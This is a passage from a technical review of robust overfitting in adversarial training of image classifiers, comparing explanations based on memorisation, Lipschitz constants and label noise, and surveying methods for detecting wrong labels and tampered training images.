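PGD training on the random labels failed to converge, and larger networks, other optimisers and different learning rates did not help. Training did converge with a perturbation budget ε of 1/255, but not with 2/255 or above. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. They prove that a small change to the parameters can change the gradient of the PGD loss by up to 2εK more than that of the ordinary loss, where K measures how strongly the gradient depends on the input.

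TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the unaltered images first. In the first 25 epochs, accuracy on unaltered training images rose while robust training accuracy did not. PGD training could also fit the random labels when the researchers started it with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced that with the loss under attack.

Despite its failure, PGD training may still lead to memorisation in normal use, because hard images are only part of the training set and most have sensible labels. Lee and colleagues' PGD network did fit its 5,000 hardest images.

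The experiments also weaken the case that the Lipschitz constant fully explains the effect. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels using several measures of complexity, including one related to the Lipschitz constant. Some networks trained on random labels had lower complexity than those trained on true labels but generalised much worse. The most reliable measure was how flat the loss is when the parameters change, which fits the success of adversarial weight perturbation against robust overfitting.

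### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly right, but they differ on which hard images do harm and where the damage appears.

| Explanation | Harmful images | Where robustness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation feature (Lee and colleagues) | Those without robust features | On new images in general |
| Lipschitz constant (Liu and colleagues) | Ambiguous or mislabelled ones | On new images in general |
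| Features of another class (Dong and colleagues) | Ambiguous ones | In the classes they resemble |

An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps to compare these explanations. They gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels and repeated the adversarial training. If the network only memorises these images, their labels should make little difference to robustness. Robust accuracy at the end of training fell by only 0.40 points with PGD training and 0.54 with TRADES, while standard accuracy fell by 4.5 and 2.7 points respectively.

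This favours the memorisation account. If the Lipschitz account were right, robustness should have fallen further, because random labels are less predictable than the original ones. The same is probably true of the account based on features of other classes, since a recognisable deer labelled "truck" should damage the recognition of deer. But the networks trained on the original labels had already lost robustness through overfitting, which may have hidden some of the harm.

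A sharper test would be to sort the hardest images by eye into ambiguous ones and atypical ones with clear content, leave out equal numbers of each in separate training runs, and measure robust accuracy for every class. If Dong and colleagues are right, leaving out ambiguous pictures of deer and horses should mainly improve robust accuracy on those two classes, and leaving out aeroplanes seen from below should not improve it on any class.

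## What do wrong labels and tampered images do to a robust model, and can they be found?

A person can sort a few hundred hard images by eye, but checking a whole training set takes too long, so researchers search for wrong labels automatically. Like the difficulty scores, their methods use a network's response to each image, but most also consider which class the network predicts instead of the given label. Low learning stability shows only that a photograph labelled "dog" is hard for the network to classify. If the network repeatedly predicts "cat" with high confidence, the label may be wrong.

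### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) presents a method that estimates how often images of one class carry the label of another. The estimate then guides the search for the wrong labels:

1. Split the dataset into parts, and use a network trained on the other parts to compute class probabilities for each part. A network that has trained on an image may have memorised its label, even a wrong one.
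2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all images that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign each image to the class whose probability reaches the threshold for that class. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. If none does, set the image aside.
4. Count the images for each combination of given label and assigned class.
5. Scale up the counts so that they add up to the full number of images with each label.
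6. From each labelled class, remove as many images as the counts suggest are wrong, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability.

Take an invented dataset with 500 images labelled "cat" and 500 labelled "dog". The threshold is 0.80 for cats and 0.75 for dogs.

| Given label | Assigned to cat | Assigned to dog | Set aside | Estimated true cats | Estimated true dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
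| Cat | 360 | 40 | 100 | 450 | 50 |
| Dog | 20 | 380 | 100 | 25 | 475 |

In each row, step 3 assigns 400 of the 500 images, so step 5 multiplies the counts by 1.25. The method estimates that 75 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. It removes the 50 images labelled "cat" that the network rates least likely to be cats, and the 25 images labelled "dog" that it rates least likely to be dogs.

Each class has its own threshold because the network is less confident about some classes than others. A probability of 0.77 for "dog" is enough for an image labelled "cat" to count as a dog. The same probability for "cat" is not enough for an image labelled "dog" to count as a cat, because the network usually gives cats a higher probability than that.

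The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In practice, people are more likely to mislabel a blurred deer than a clear one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's results on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10H, which records how much people disagree about each image. The errors the method found did not match those that people recognised, so a person still needs to check flagged images.

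### Margins and attack steps

The area under the margin (AUM), which Geoff Pleiss and others introduced in 2020, uses the whole training run. In each epoch, it compares the network's score for the given label with its highest score for any other class:

AUM(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ [z_y(x, t) − max over c ≠ y of z_c(x, t)]

Here z_c(x, t) is the score for class c at epoch t, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A low AUM suggests a wrong label.

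Suppose a cat labelled "dog" has margins of −2, −3, −2 and +2 over four epochs. By the end the network has memorised the wrong label, but the image's AUM, the average of these margins, is still −1.25. A clear photograph of a dog might have margins of 1, 3, 5 and 6, giving an AUM of 3.75.

Adversarial training also gives a clue to which labels are wrong. In 2021, Jianing Zhu and others proposed counting the PGD steps needed to change the network's answer for an image, and treating the label as suspect if one step is enough. For example, if a deer is labelled "horse", the network still has many correctly labelled deer to learn from. Even after it starts to answer "horse" for this image, it does so only in a small region around the image, and a single step can be enough to leave that region.

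The count also depends heavily on the network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) attacked three networks with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.1, using images that each network had classified correctly. With standard training, most images failed at the first step. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.1, the failures were spread over many steps, and at 0.2, many images survived all 20. The count can therefore rank images only if the network is neither too weak nor too robust for the attack. It also has the same weakness as the difficulty scores, because a hard image with a correct label may lie just as close to the boundary.

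### How many labels are wrong?

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and others used confident learning to flag possibly mislabeled images in popular test sets, then paid people to check them. They confirmed wrong labels for 0.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 5.85% in CIFAR-100. The true rates may be higher, since nobody checked the images the method didn't flag.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes label noise in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "not at all uncommon", while Dong and colleagues consider it marginal in the standard datasets. A rate of about half a percent fits both descriptions. If the training sets have the same error rates as the test sets, about 270 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are wrong, and about 2,900 of CIFAR-100's.

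These numbers help explain why Dong and colleagues found that their least stable CIFAR-10 images were not simply mislabelled. Even if all 270 wrong labels were among the hardest 10,000 images, they would make up only 2.7% of that group. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 29%, so wrong labels could be a substantial part of the problem there.

Cheaply collected datasets have many more errors. An estimated 20% or so of the labels are wrong in both WebVision (2.4 million images from the web) and Food-101N (about 310,000 photographs of food). Researchers also run experiments on CIFAR-10N-Worst, which replaces the labels of CIFAR-10 with answers from paid online workers and uses a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one. As a result, 40.21% of its labels are wrong.

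### Telling wrong labels from hard images

Many methods for training with label noise keep only the images with a small loss. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) show why this is unreliable in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10N-Worst and averaged each image's loss over the first 30 epochs. Some correctly labelled images of dogs had an average loss above 1.2, as high as that of images of cats labelled "dog". A strict limit on the loss therefore rejects many correctly labelled images, while a loose one lets in many wrong labels.

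For the hard dogs, however, the network's probability for "dog" rose faster than for any other class, whereas for the cats labelled "dog", its probability for "cat" rose slightly faster than for "dog".

Pan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between images of the same class. Correctly labelled images of dogs have much in common, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. As long as correct labels outnumber any particular kind of error, the early updates tend to move the network's prediction for each image towards its true class, even if the image is mislabelled. Once the network has fitted most of the correctly labelled images, their gradients shrink, and it starts to memorise the wrong labels.

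Confidence tracking uses this difference to identify correct labels. For each class c other than the given label y, it records the gap between the two probabilities in every epoch:

d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t)

The Mann-Kendall test then checks whether the gap tends to rise. It counts the pairs of epochs in which the later gap is larger, subtracts the pairs in which it is smaller, and converts the difference into a standard normal value Z. The method accepts the label if Z is above 2.33 (a significance level of 1%) for every other class.

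Suppose the gap between "dog" and "cat" is −0.30, −0.22, −0.25, −0.10 and 0.05 over five epochs. Among the ten pairs of epochs, the gap rises from the earlier to the later epoch in nine and falls in one, which gives a Z of about 1.7. Five epochs are too few to accept the label. If the gap rose in 40 of the 45 pairs over ten epochs, Z would be about 3.0 and this gap would pass. The label can pass even while its probability is low and its loss is high, because only the direction of the change matters.

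The 1% level should not be taken literally. The test assumes independent measurements, but a network's outputs in neighbouring epochs are closely related.

Pan and colleagues combine confidence tracking with an existing selection method and keep an image if either method accepts it. The table shows standard accuracy after standard training, averaged over five runs. The "loss mixture" method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.

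| Dataset and label noise | No selection | Loss mixture | Loss mixture + tracking | AUM | AUM + tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 77.41% | 88.07% | 89.11% | 87.80% | 87.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | 83.78% | 89.45% | 90.55% | 88.21% | 89.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human | 77.94% | 86.63% | 87.33% | 86.22% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 46.82% | 63.95% | 65.17% | 64.90% | 64.99% |
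| CIFAR-100, 40% similar classes | 45.70% | 65.29% | 68.84% | 61.25% | 63.80% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human | 52.82% | 60.22% | 62.73% | 61.75% | 62.05% |

Most of the gain comes from selecting samples at all. Tracking adds at most another 3.6 points, and tends to help more when the noise isn't random. Random wrong labels have little in common, so a network fits them slowly and their loss stays high. When people mistake trucks for cars, the errors are similar and the network learns them quickly, so the loss no longer separates them well from hard images.

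Tracking helps mainly by keeping images that the other methods would have rejected. On CIFAR-100, adding tracking to the loss mixture raised the average share of correctly labelled images it kept from 69.3% to 82.4%. For AUM, the share rose only from 84.1% to 85.6%.

Pan and colleagues used standard training, so it is unclear how well the method would work with adversarial training. An attack lowers the probability of the given label in every epoch, which could hide a slow rise in that probability for hard images.

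*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals with another cause of high loss: images that belong to none of the classes, such as a chair in a collection of animals. The method first measures how far the network's probabilities depart from the given label, and accepts the label if the departure is small for either the image or its nearest neighbours. The neighbours could lead it to accept the label of an aeroplane photographed from below, if the network has learned a few similar photographs with correct labels.

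For the remaining images, Sun and colleagues compare the network's predictions for two altered versions of the same image. If the predictions differ widely, they treat the image as belonging to none of the classes. Otherwise, they assume it belongs to one of the classes but is mislabeled. An ambiguous image could also produce unstable predictions, so this check may confuse some hard images with irrelevant ones.

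### How a fitted wrong label makes a network vulnerable

A network can memorise many wrong labels and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues argue that memorising these labels makes the network vulnerable to attack. Its errors may be confined to small regions around the mislabelled images, where new images rarely fall by chance, but an attacker can move an image into one of these regions.

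Their main theorem assumes that a large share of all images, at least c₁, falls into K groups. Each group fits inside a ball of radius ρ, contains only one true class and holds at least a share c₂/K of the images. Someone then flips each training label with probability η. If the number of training images m satisfies

m ≥ K/(η · c₂) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error of at least c₁ under attacks with a budget of 2ρ.

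Suppose all images fall into 100 equally common groups, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 1, and 1% of the labels are wrong. For a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 76,000 training images. Each group then contains about 760 of them, with seven or eight mislabeled, and every group very likely has at least one mislabeled image. Any two images in a group lie within 2ρ of each other, so an attacker can turn any image into one that the classifier gets wrong. With 5% wrong labels, about 15,000 training images are enough.

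The proof works for any classifier, even one that is wrong only on the mislabelled images themselves. But its groups are unrealistic for photographs. With a budget of 8/255, two images in the same group could differ by at most eight units in any colour value, and different photographs are almost never that similar. Covering CIFAR-10 would take an enormous number of groups, so the theorem shows how the damage can arise but not how large it is.

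Sanyal and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them. In their experiments, error under attack rose with the rate of wrong labels when networks fitted the training data perfectly, but removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust.

Later theory extends the result. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger guarantee that wrong labels reduce robustness when the training set is large, and shows that the kinds of function a network tends to learn can make the harm much greater. Its experiments suggest that human labeling mistakes are less harmful than random wrong labels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow without limit even when the true function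 is robust. The fitted function becomes too steep, as in the theory of Liu and colleagues.

All these results depend on the network fitting the wrong labels, which adversarial training partly prevents. Sanyal and colleagues inspected every training image that their robust networks misclassified and found some wrong labels, but also correctly labelled images of unusual animals. They suggest that adversarial training treats a rare dog like a cat labelled "dog" and fits neither. Failing to learn the rare dogs lowers standard accuracy a little, because the test set contains similar ones.

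This protection weakens late in training. The network that Lee and colleagues trained with PGD eventually reached up to 100% robust accuracy on its 5,000 hardest training images. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024; not the group that designed MLCAT) used the size of the loss gradient to look for signs of such memorisation. In standard training, the gradient shrinks towards zero if the labels are clean, but grows if the network is memorising many wrong ones. In PGD training on ordinary CIFAR-10, it stayed almost constant until the first cut in the learning rate, then grew as robust overfitting set in.

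Yu and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising noisy labels. But CIFAR-10 has few human labelling errors, and fitting hard images with correct labels might produce the same growth. They trace much of the noise to the attacks, which change the images but not their labels.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Yu and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random label. About a tenth of these labels were correct by chance, so about 36% of all the training labels were wrong. Without label refinement, the network eventually fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and its training accuracy ended up more than 50 percentage points above its test accuracy. Refining the labels with the help of the network's own predictions almost eliminated this gap.

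The paper also compares noise rates from 0% to 80%, but its table gives a single unnamed figure for each rate instead of standard and robust accuracy. The figure rises with the noise, so it is probably an error rate or the gap between training and test accuracy. At 20% noise, it is 37.8 with ordinary labels and 33.8 with refined labels. At 80% noise, it is 81.6 with ordinary labels and 78.9 with refined labels. The paper doesn't state whether these networks were adversarially trained, so the figures are weak evidence about robustness.

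*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and others, who found that wrong labels in adversarial training lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but robust accuracy less. *NoiLIn* then shows that wrong labels can even help if they keep changing. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and flipped a new random selection of labels in every batch, at rates from 5% to 50%. PGD training uses each label twice, first to choose the perturbation and then as the answer the network learns, and they flipped the labels for each use separately.

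When only the attack used the flipped labels, standard accuracy rose with the noise rate and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell. If a deer is labeled "horse" during the attack, PGD changes the image to lower the network's confidence in "horse", which may make the deer look even more like a deer. The network then trains on an image that is barely attacked, so the result resembles a mixture of standard and adversarial training.

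When only the learning step used the flipped labels, robust accuracy at the last epoch rose with the noise rate, and robust overfitting became much weaker. Results were very similar when both steps used the flipped labels. In the learning-step experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the noise rate no higher than 30% because too much noise early on makes training unstable or causes it to fail.

These temporary errors are very different from a mistake that stays in the dataset. With 30% noise over 120 epochs, an image has its correct label in about 84 epochs and each of the nine wrong ones in about four. The network never sees the same wrong label for long enough to memorise it. On average, the loss is

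0.7 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 0.033 · [sum of L(f(x + δ), c) over the nine wrong classes c]

This is the loss for a softened label that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, so the method works much like label smoothing with some added randomness.

The full NoiLIn method starts with little label noise and increases it whenever robust accuracy on separate validation images falls. This avoids the early instability and still allows noise rates of 40% or more later in training, which were necessary in the experiments to control robust overfitting. Combining NoiLIn with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation in a Wide ResNet improved standard accuracy by 2.2% and left robust accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged. The method assumes that the original labels are correct, so these results are not a reason to leave real labeling errors in a dataset.

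### Which images have the wrong labels

The effect of a permanent wrong label also depends on the image. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images random labels, robust accuracy hardly changed (see the previous section). They repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, and robust accuracy declined steadily during training. Standard accuracy fell in both cases.

About 4,500 of the random labels, or 9% of the training set, were wrong. This is roughly 17 times the error rate that Northcutt and others confirmed for CIFAR-10's test set. If adding this many errors to the hardest images makes almost no difference to robust accuracy, the few errors already in CIFAR-10 are unlikely to explain robust overfitting.

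Removing the same 5,000 hard images did raise robust accuracy. The memorisation model of Lee and colleagues explains the difference. A network that memorises a wrong label still relies on details that an attacker can exploit, whereas removing the image takes those details out of training.

The harm from mislabelling easy images fits the argument of Sanyal and colleagues. An easy image resembles many others, so a network that fits a wrong label on it may become vulnerable on all of them. An unusual image has few close neighbours to affect. This could also explain why human labelling mistakes do less damage than random ones, since people tend to mislabel ambiguous images, while random mistakes fall mostly on clear ones.

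If this is right, the most harmful errors should also be the easiest to find. When someone has labelled a clear photograph of a ship "truck", a network trained on the rest of the data will predict "ship" with high confidence, and confident learning will probably flag the label. The errors that detection methods miss are more likely to be on ambiguous images, where they seem to reduce mainly standard accuracy.

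### Tampered images

Random changes to the training images themselves are less dangerous than wrong labels. Yu and colleagues added strong random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and even replaced their pixels with random ones, without causing overfitting. Deliberately designed changes can do far more damage. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* reports what happened when a ResNet-18 had adversarial training on altered images with their original labels:

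| Dataset | Standard accuracy, original images | Standard accuracy, tampered images | Robust accuracy (PGD), original images | Robust accuracy (PGD), tampered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 51.71% | 0.57% |
| SVHN | 91.43% | 63.88% | 56.88% | 0.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.52% | 46.72% | 27.18% | 11.52% |

The changes went up to 32/255 per colour value, four times the usual attack budget, so they may be visible on close inspection. There is no good evidence yet that learning stability or the other difficulty scores can catch such images, and these scores may well miss them. On CIFAR-10, the network reached more than 90% robust accuracy on the tampered training images, so most of them would count as easy. Filtering out hard samples would then keep the tampered images and might remove unaltered ones.

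## How can an adversarial perturbation make a correct label wrong?

CIFAR-10 has too few annotation errors to explain robust overfitting, but adversarial training may create many more label errors. It alters every image in every epoch and keeps the original label. If an attack makes a deer look partly like a horse, the previously correct label "deer" no longer quite fits the image that the network trains on.

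Dong, Liu and Shang, who had earlier ranked images by learning stability, argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021; final version presented at NeurIPS 2022) that this mismatch acts as label noise even in a perfectly labelled dataset, and that it causes robust overfitting.

### True label distributions

The argument treats the correct label of an image as a set of probabilities, the true label distribution. For a blurred photograph, these could be the shares of people who would choose each class. Suppose an attack changes them as follows:

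| | Deer | Horse | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attacked image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It is half the sum of the differences between them:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|

Here the distance is ½ · (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no class.

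Among 100 photographs like this one, 70 might be labelled "deer", 20 "horse" and 10 "dog". If the correct numbers after the attack are 50, 40 and 10, at least 20 of the old labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of wrong labels in a training set is at least the average total variation distance between the assigned and true label distributions.

Their example starts with many identical images that certainly belong to one class, say "ship". The attack moves 10% of the probability to the nine other classes, about 1.1% to each. The distance between the old and new label distributions is ½ · (0.10 + 9 × 0.011) ≈ 0.10, so about 10% of the labels are effectively wrong. In CIFAR-10, that would be 5,000 training images, compared with an estimated 270 annotation errors.

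However, all the ships in this example still have the same label, so the network has no contradictory labels to memorise and only learns to be too certain. Label noise usually harms training by giving similar images different labels. That would happen here only if attacked images from different classes resembled each other, as when an attacked deer looks like a horse.

### A lower bound on the noise

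The main theorem gives a minimum for the share of wrong labels after an attack. With probability at least 1 − δ,

noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the perturbation budget.
- q is the average probability of the given label under the true label distribution of the unaltered image. Dong and colleagues call it data quality.
- L is the Lipschitz constant near each image, which limits how fast the probability of the given label can change as the image changes.
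- σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of this probability within the budget. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes.
- N is the number of training images. For 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the last term subtracts 0.6 percentage points.

In the proof, the attack takes one step in the direction that lowers the probability of the given label fastest. The steeper the slope of this probability, the more the true label distribution changes. The term with σ_M accounts for any flattening of the slope during the step.

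Dong and colleagues estimate the slope by comparing the image with the nearest version of it whose label is certain, where the probability peaks at 1 and the slope is zero. An image whose label has probability p must be at least (1 − p)/L away from that peak, and its slope must be at least σ_m times that distance. An ambiguous image therefore lies on a steeper slope than a clear one, and the same attack changes its true label more. So the bound grows as q falls, which would explain why hard images are associated with robust overfitting.

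### Problems with the bound

The table shows the bound for invented values, with L, σ_m and σ_M all equal to 1 and no sampling term.

| Data quality q | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 0.75% |
| 0.9 | 0.25% | 0% | −0.75% |
| 1.0 | −0.25% | −1.00% | −2.25% |

A share of wrong labels can't be negative, so a negative bound gives no information. Only the first term of the bound is proportional to the budget, although Dong and colleagues describe the noise itself that way. The second term grows with ε², so a larger budget eventually lowers the bound.

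When q = 1, the first term disappears and the bound is never positive. The ship example starts at q = 1 because the unaltered images certainly show ships. The 10% noise in that example comes from assuming that the attack shifts the true label by 10%, not from the theorem.

The proof also relies on conditions that may not hold for a real network. It assumes an attack that takes a single step using a classifier that knows the true label distribution, whereas PGD usually takes ten steps against an imperfect network. A version of the image whose label is not in doubt must also lie within the perturbation budget, because the curvature limits apply only there. For the blurred deer, changing each colour value by at most eight units would have to be enough to make it unmistakably a deer.

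The condition σ_m > 0 is itself a problem because, taken literally, it means that the probability curves upwards in every direction and so has no peak. The proof makes sense if σ_m instead stands for the size of a downward curvature. Even then, the condition would require every possible change to the image to affect the slope, including a change to one background pixel.

A second theorem covers attacks on a trained network. It subtracts further terms for the error in the network's predictions. These terms depend on how many groups of very similar images the dataset contains. If the groups are only as wide as the perturbation budget, almost every CIFAR-10 image is in a group of its own. One of the error terms is then above 4, although the total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The theory therefore describes how attacks could create label noise, but it doesn't establish how much they create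 in a real dataset.

### Training on fixed adversarial images

If attacks create label noise, training on attacked images should cause overfitting even when the perturbations stay fixed. To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images once, using a robust ResNet-18 trained with PGD and early stopping. They then used standard training to train a new WideResNet-28-5 for 1,000 epochs on the attacked images with their original labels.

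The network overfitted clearly when the perturbation budget was large, for example 16/255. It did not overfit on unaltered images or on images with added random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a level chosen to make the test error similar to that for attacked images.

So neither altering the inputs nor making the task harder is enough to cause overfitting. But adversarial perturbations differ from Gaussian noise in more than their effect on the true label. The attack computes these patterns from the image, its label and a network, and a new network may be able to memorise them. The clear effect also came at twice the usual perturbation budget, and nobody checked whether people would still recognise the attacked images as their labelled classes.

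In two further experiments with PGD training, robust overfitting grew with the perturbation budget on 5,000 random images and, at a fixed budget of 8/255, was weaker on images of higher quality. Both results match the label-noise theory. However, quality was measured as the average probability that ten PGD-trained networks gave to the correct class on the unaltered image, so an aeroplane seen from below can score low even though its true label is certain. The memorisation and Lipschitz explanations also predict less overfitting on easier images, so the second experiment does not favour label noise over them.

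### Epoch-wise double descent

In standard training with many wrong labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Dong and colleagues reasoned that if adversarial training has label noise of its own, it should show the same pattern.

They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with PGD for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. In a WideResNet-28-5, robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent, and that normal training runs are too short to show the rest.

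Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena. They found that robust error followed a double-descent curve as they varied network size, while longer training only made robustness worse. Their training runs were much shorter.

The second fall also appeared in networks of other designs, and with learning rates that rose and fell in a cycle or decreased smoothly. Most studies of robust overfitting use the kind of schedule that cuts the learning rate sharply at two points. With that schedule, the second fall did not clearly appear within 1,000 epochs, so it is of little practical help. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small learning rate late in training delays it.

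Results from standard training support the link between double descent and noise. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) present a mathematical model in which double descent occurs only above a critical level of noise. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) largely removed double descent by updating the training labels after the first 40 epochs. But Stephenson and Lee's model also assumes that the data have useful features that the network learns slowly. Hard images may well contain such features, so observing double descent in adversarial training isn't enough to tell how much of it is due to label noise.

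### Labels from a robust network

If the old labels no longer fit the attacked images, better labels should reduce robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues take them from a network that has already had adversarial training:

1. Train a robust network in the usual way.
2. Start training a second network. For each attacked image, compute the first network's class probabilities.
3. Adjust how confident these probabilities are by a temperature T.
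4. Mix the result with the original label in the proportion λ to 1 − λ, and train the second network on this mixture.

If z_j is the first network's score for class j, the adjusted probability is

p_j(T) = exp(z_j/T) / Σₖ exp(z_k/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model with three classes gives a perturbed image of a deer scores of 2 for "deer", 1 for "horse" and 0 for "dog". The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.57, 0.29 and 0.15 at T = 1.47. With λ = 0.8, the new label is 0.65 for "deer", 0.23 for "horse" and 0.12 for "dog".

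Training one network on the predictions of another is called distillation, and earlier work had used it against robust overfitting with fixed values of T = 2 and λ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues choose the values automatically. They attack a set of validation images and select the T and λ that give the lowest average cross-entropy loss. Mixing in the correct labels at this point would give away the answers, so they use the predictions of an overfitted network in place of the original labels.

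The table gives accuracy for a pre-activation ResNet-18 with PGD training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Labels | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Standard, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, fixed values | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, automatic values | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% |
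| CIFAR-100 | Original | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, fixed values | 25.77% | 23.58% | 57.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, automatic values | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Distilled, fixed values | 17.86% | 17.18% | 47.73% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Distilled, automatic values | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.46% |

With automatic values, robust overfitting almost disappears. Robust accuracy at the best epoch rises by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rises by about 1.5 points, whereas removing hard images usually lowered it. The published tables have no error bars, but the fall in robust accuracy after the best epoch also shrank to less than half a point in three other networks. In one of these, a WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy at the best epoch rose from 52.29% to 54.17%. With TRADES,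 the gain at the best epoch was only 0.25 points. The method requires training an extra network beforehand, which roughly doubles the computation.

These results show that the method works, but not that it works by correcting wrong labels. The validation images are attacked images with their original labels, which are as noisy as the training labels if the theory is right. Choosing the values with the lowest loss on these images therefore favors those that best predict the original labels, which may not be the values that best match what the attacked images show. The benefit could come just from making the labels less certain. Adversarial weight perturbation also nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 without changing any labels.

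Dong and colleagues acknowledge that using one temperature T and one mixing proportion λ for all images can improve the labels only on average. They checked this on blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images, whose blend proportions give the true label distribution. The best T for individual images was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best λ mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Do attacked images still match their labels?

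Researchers can test whether attacks change what an image shows by asking people to classify the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used AutoAttack at 8/255 to perturb the CIFAR-10 test set against a very robust network, which still classified 73.71% of the images correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 images that the network got wrong.

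The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, chose the original label. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attacked image clearly showed another class. The three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions.

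So an attack within the usual budget can make a correct label wrong. But the study had only three human judges, all members of the research team. It also used test images and a much more robust network than the ones in the overfitting experiments, and attacks on robust networks tend to change images more noticeably to people. Bartoldson and colleagues give only one example from a training attack, an image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD.

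In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised more than 80% of images attacked at 8/255 as altered, but noticing a change doesn't mean they would have given the images a different label.

### Later evidence on the cause

Some later work, including *Soften to Defend*, adopts the label-noise explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that flipping labels reduces robust overfitting, which is compatible with this explanation because they flipped different labels in every batch, so the network could not memorise the errors.

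Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation of robust overfitting. An attacked image that no longer fits its label should have a large loss until the network memorises the label. But when Yu and colleagues, who designed MLCAT, excluded images with large losses from about epoch 100 onward, robust overfitting continued.

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, ran a broader version of the experiment with fixed adversarial images. They saved a network at many points during PGD training and used each saved version to attack the training and test images. For each version, they then trained a new network on the attacked training images with standard training and tested it on the attacked test images. They repeated the experiments five times.

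On CIFAR-10, average test error rose from 3.6% with attacks from the 80th saved version to 23.89% with attacks from the 120th. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Robust overfitting set in over the same period. On MNIST, the error stayed low and there was no robust overfitting.

The budget and the original images didn't change, so the main bound can't explain the rise. The perturbations even became smaller on average, which should, if anything, distort the true labels less. But their spread increased, meaning that attacks from slightly different starting points around the same image ended up farther apart. Tian and Mao suspect that the network's decision boundary becomes more complicated as it memorises the training images. They consider the causes of robust overfitting far from settled.

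The 3.6% error also suggests that few labels were effectively wrong before overfitting began. However, the attacks used the correct labels of the test images, so the perturbations may have helped the new network recover those labels.

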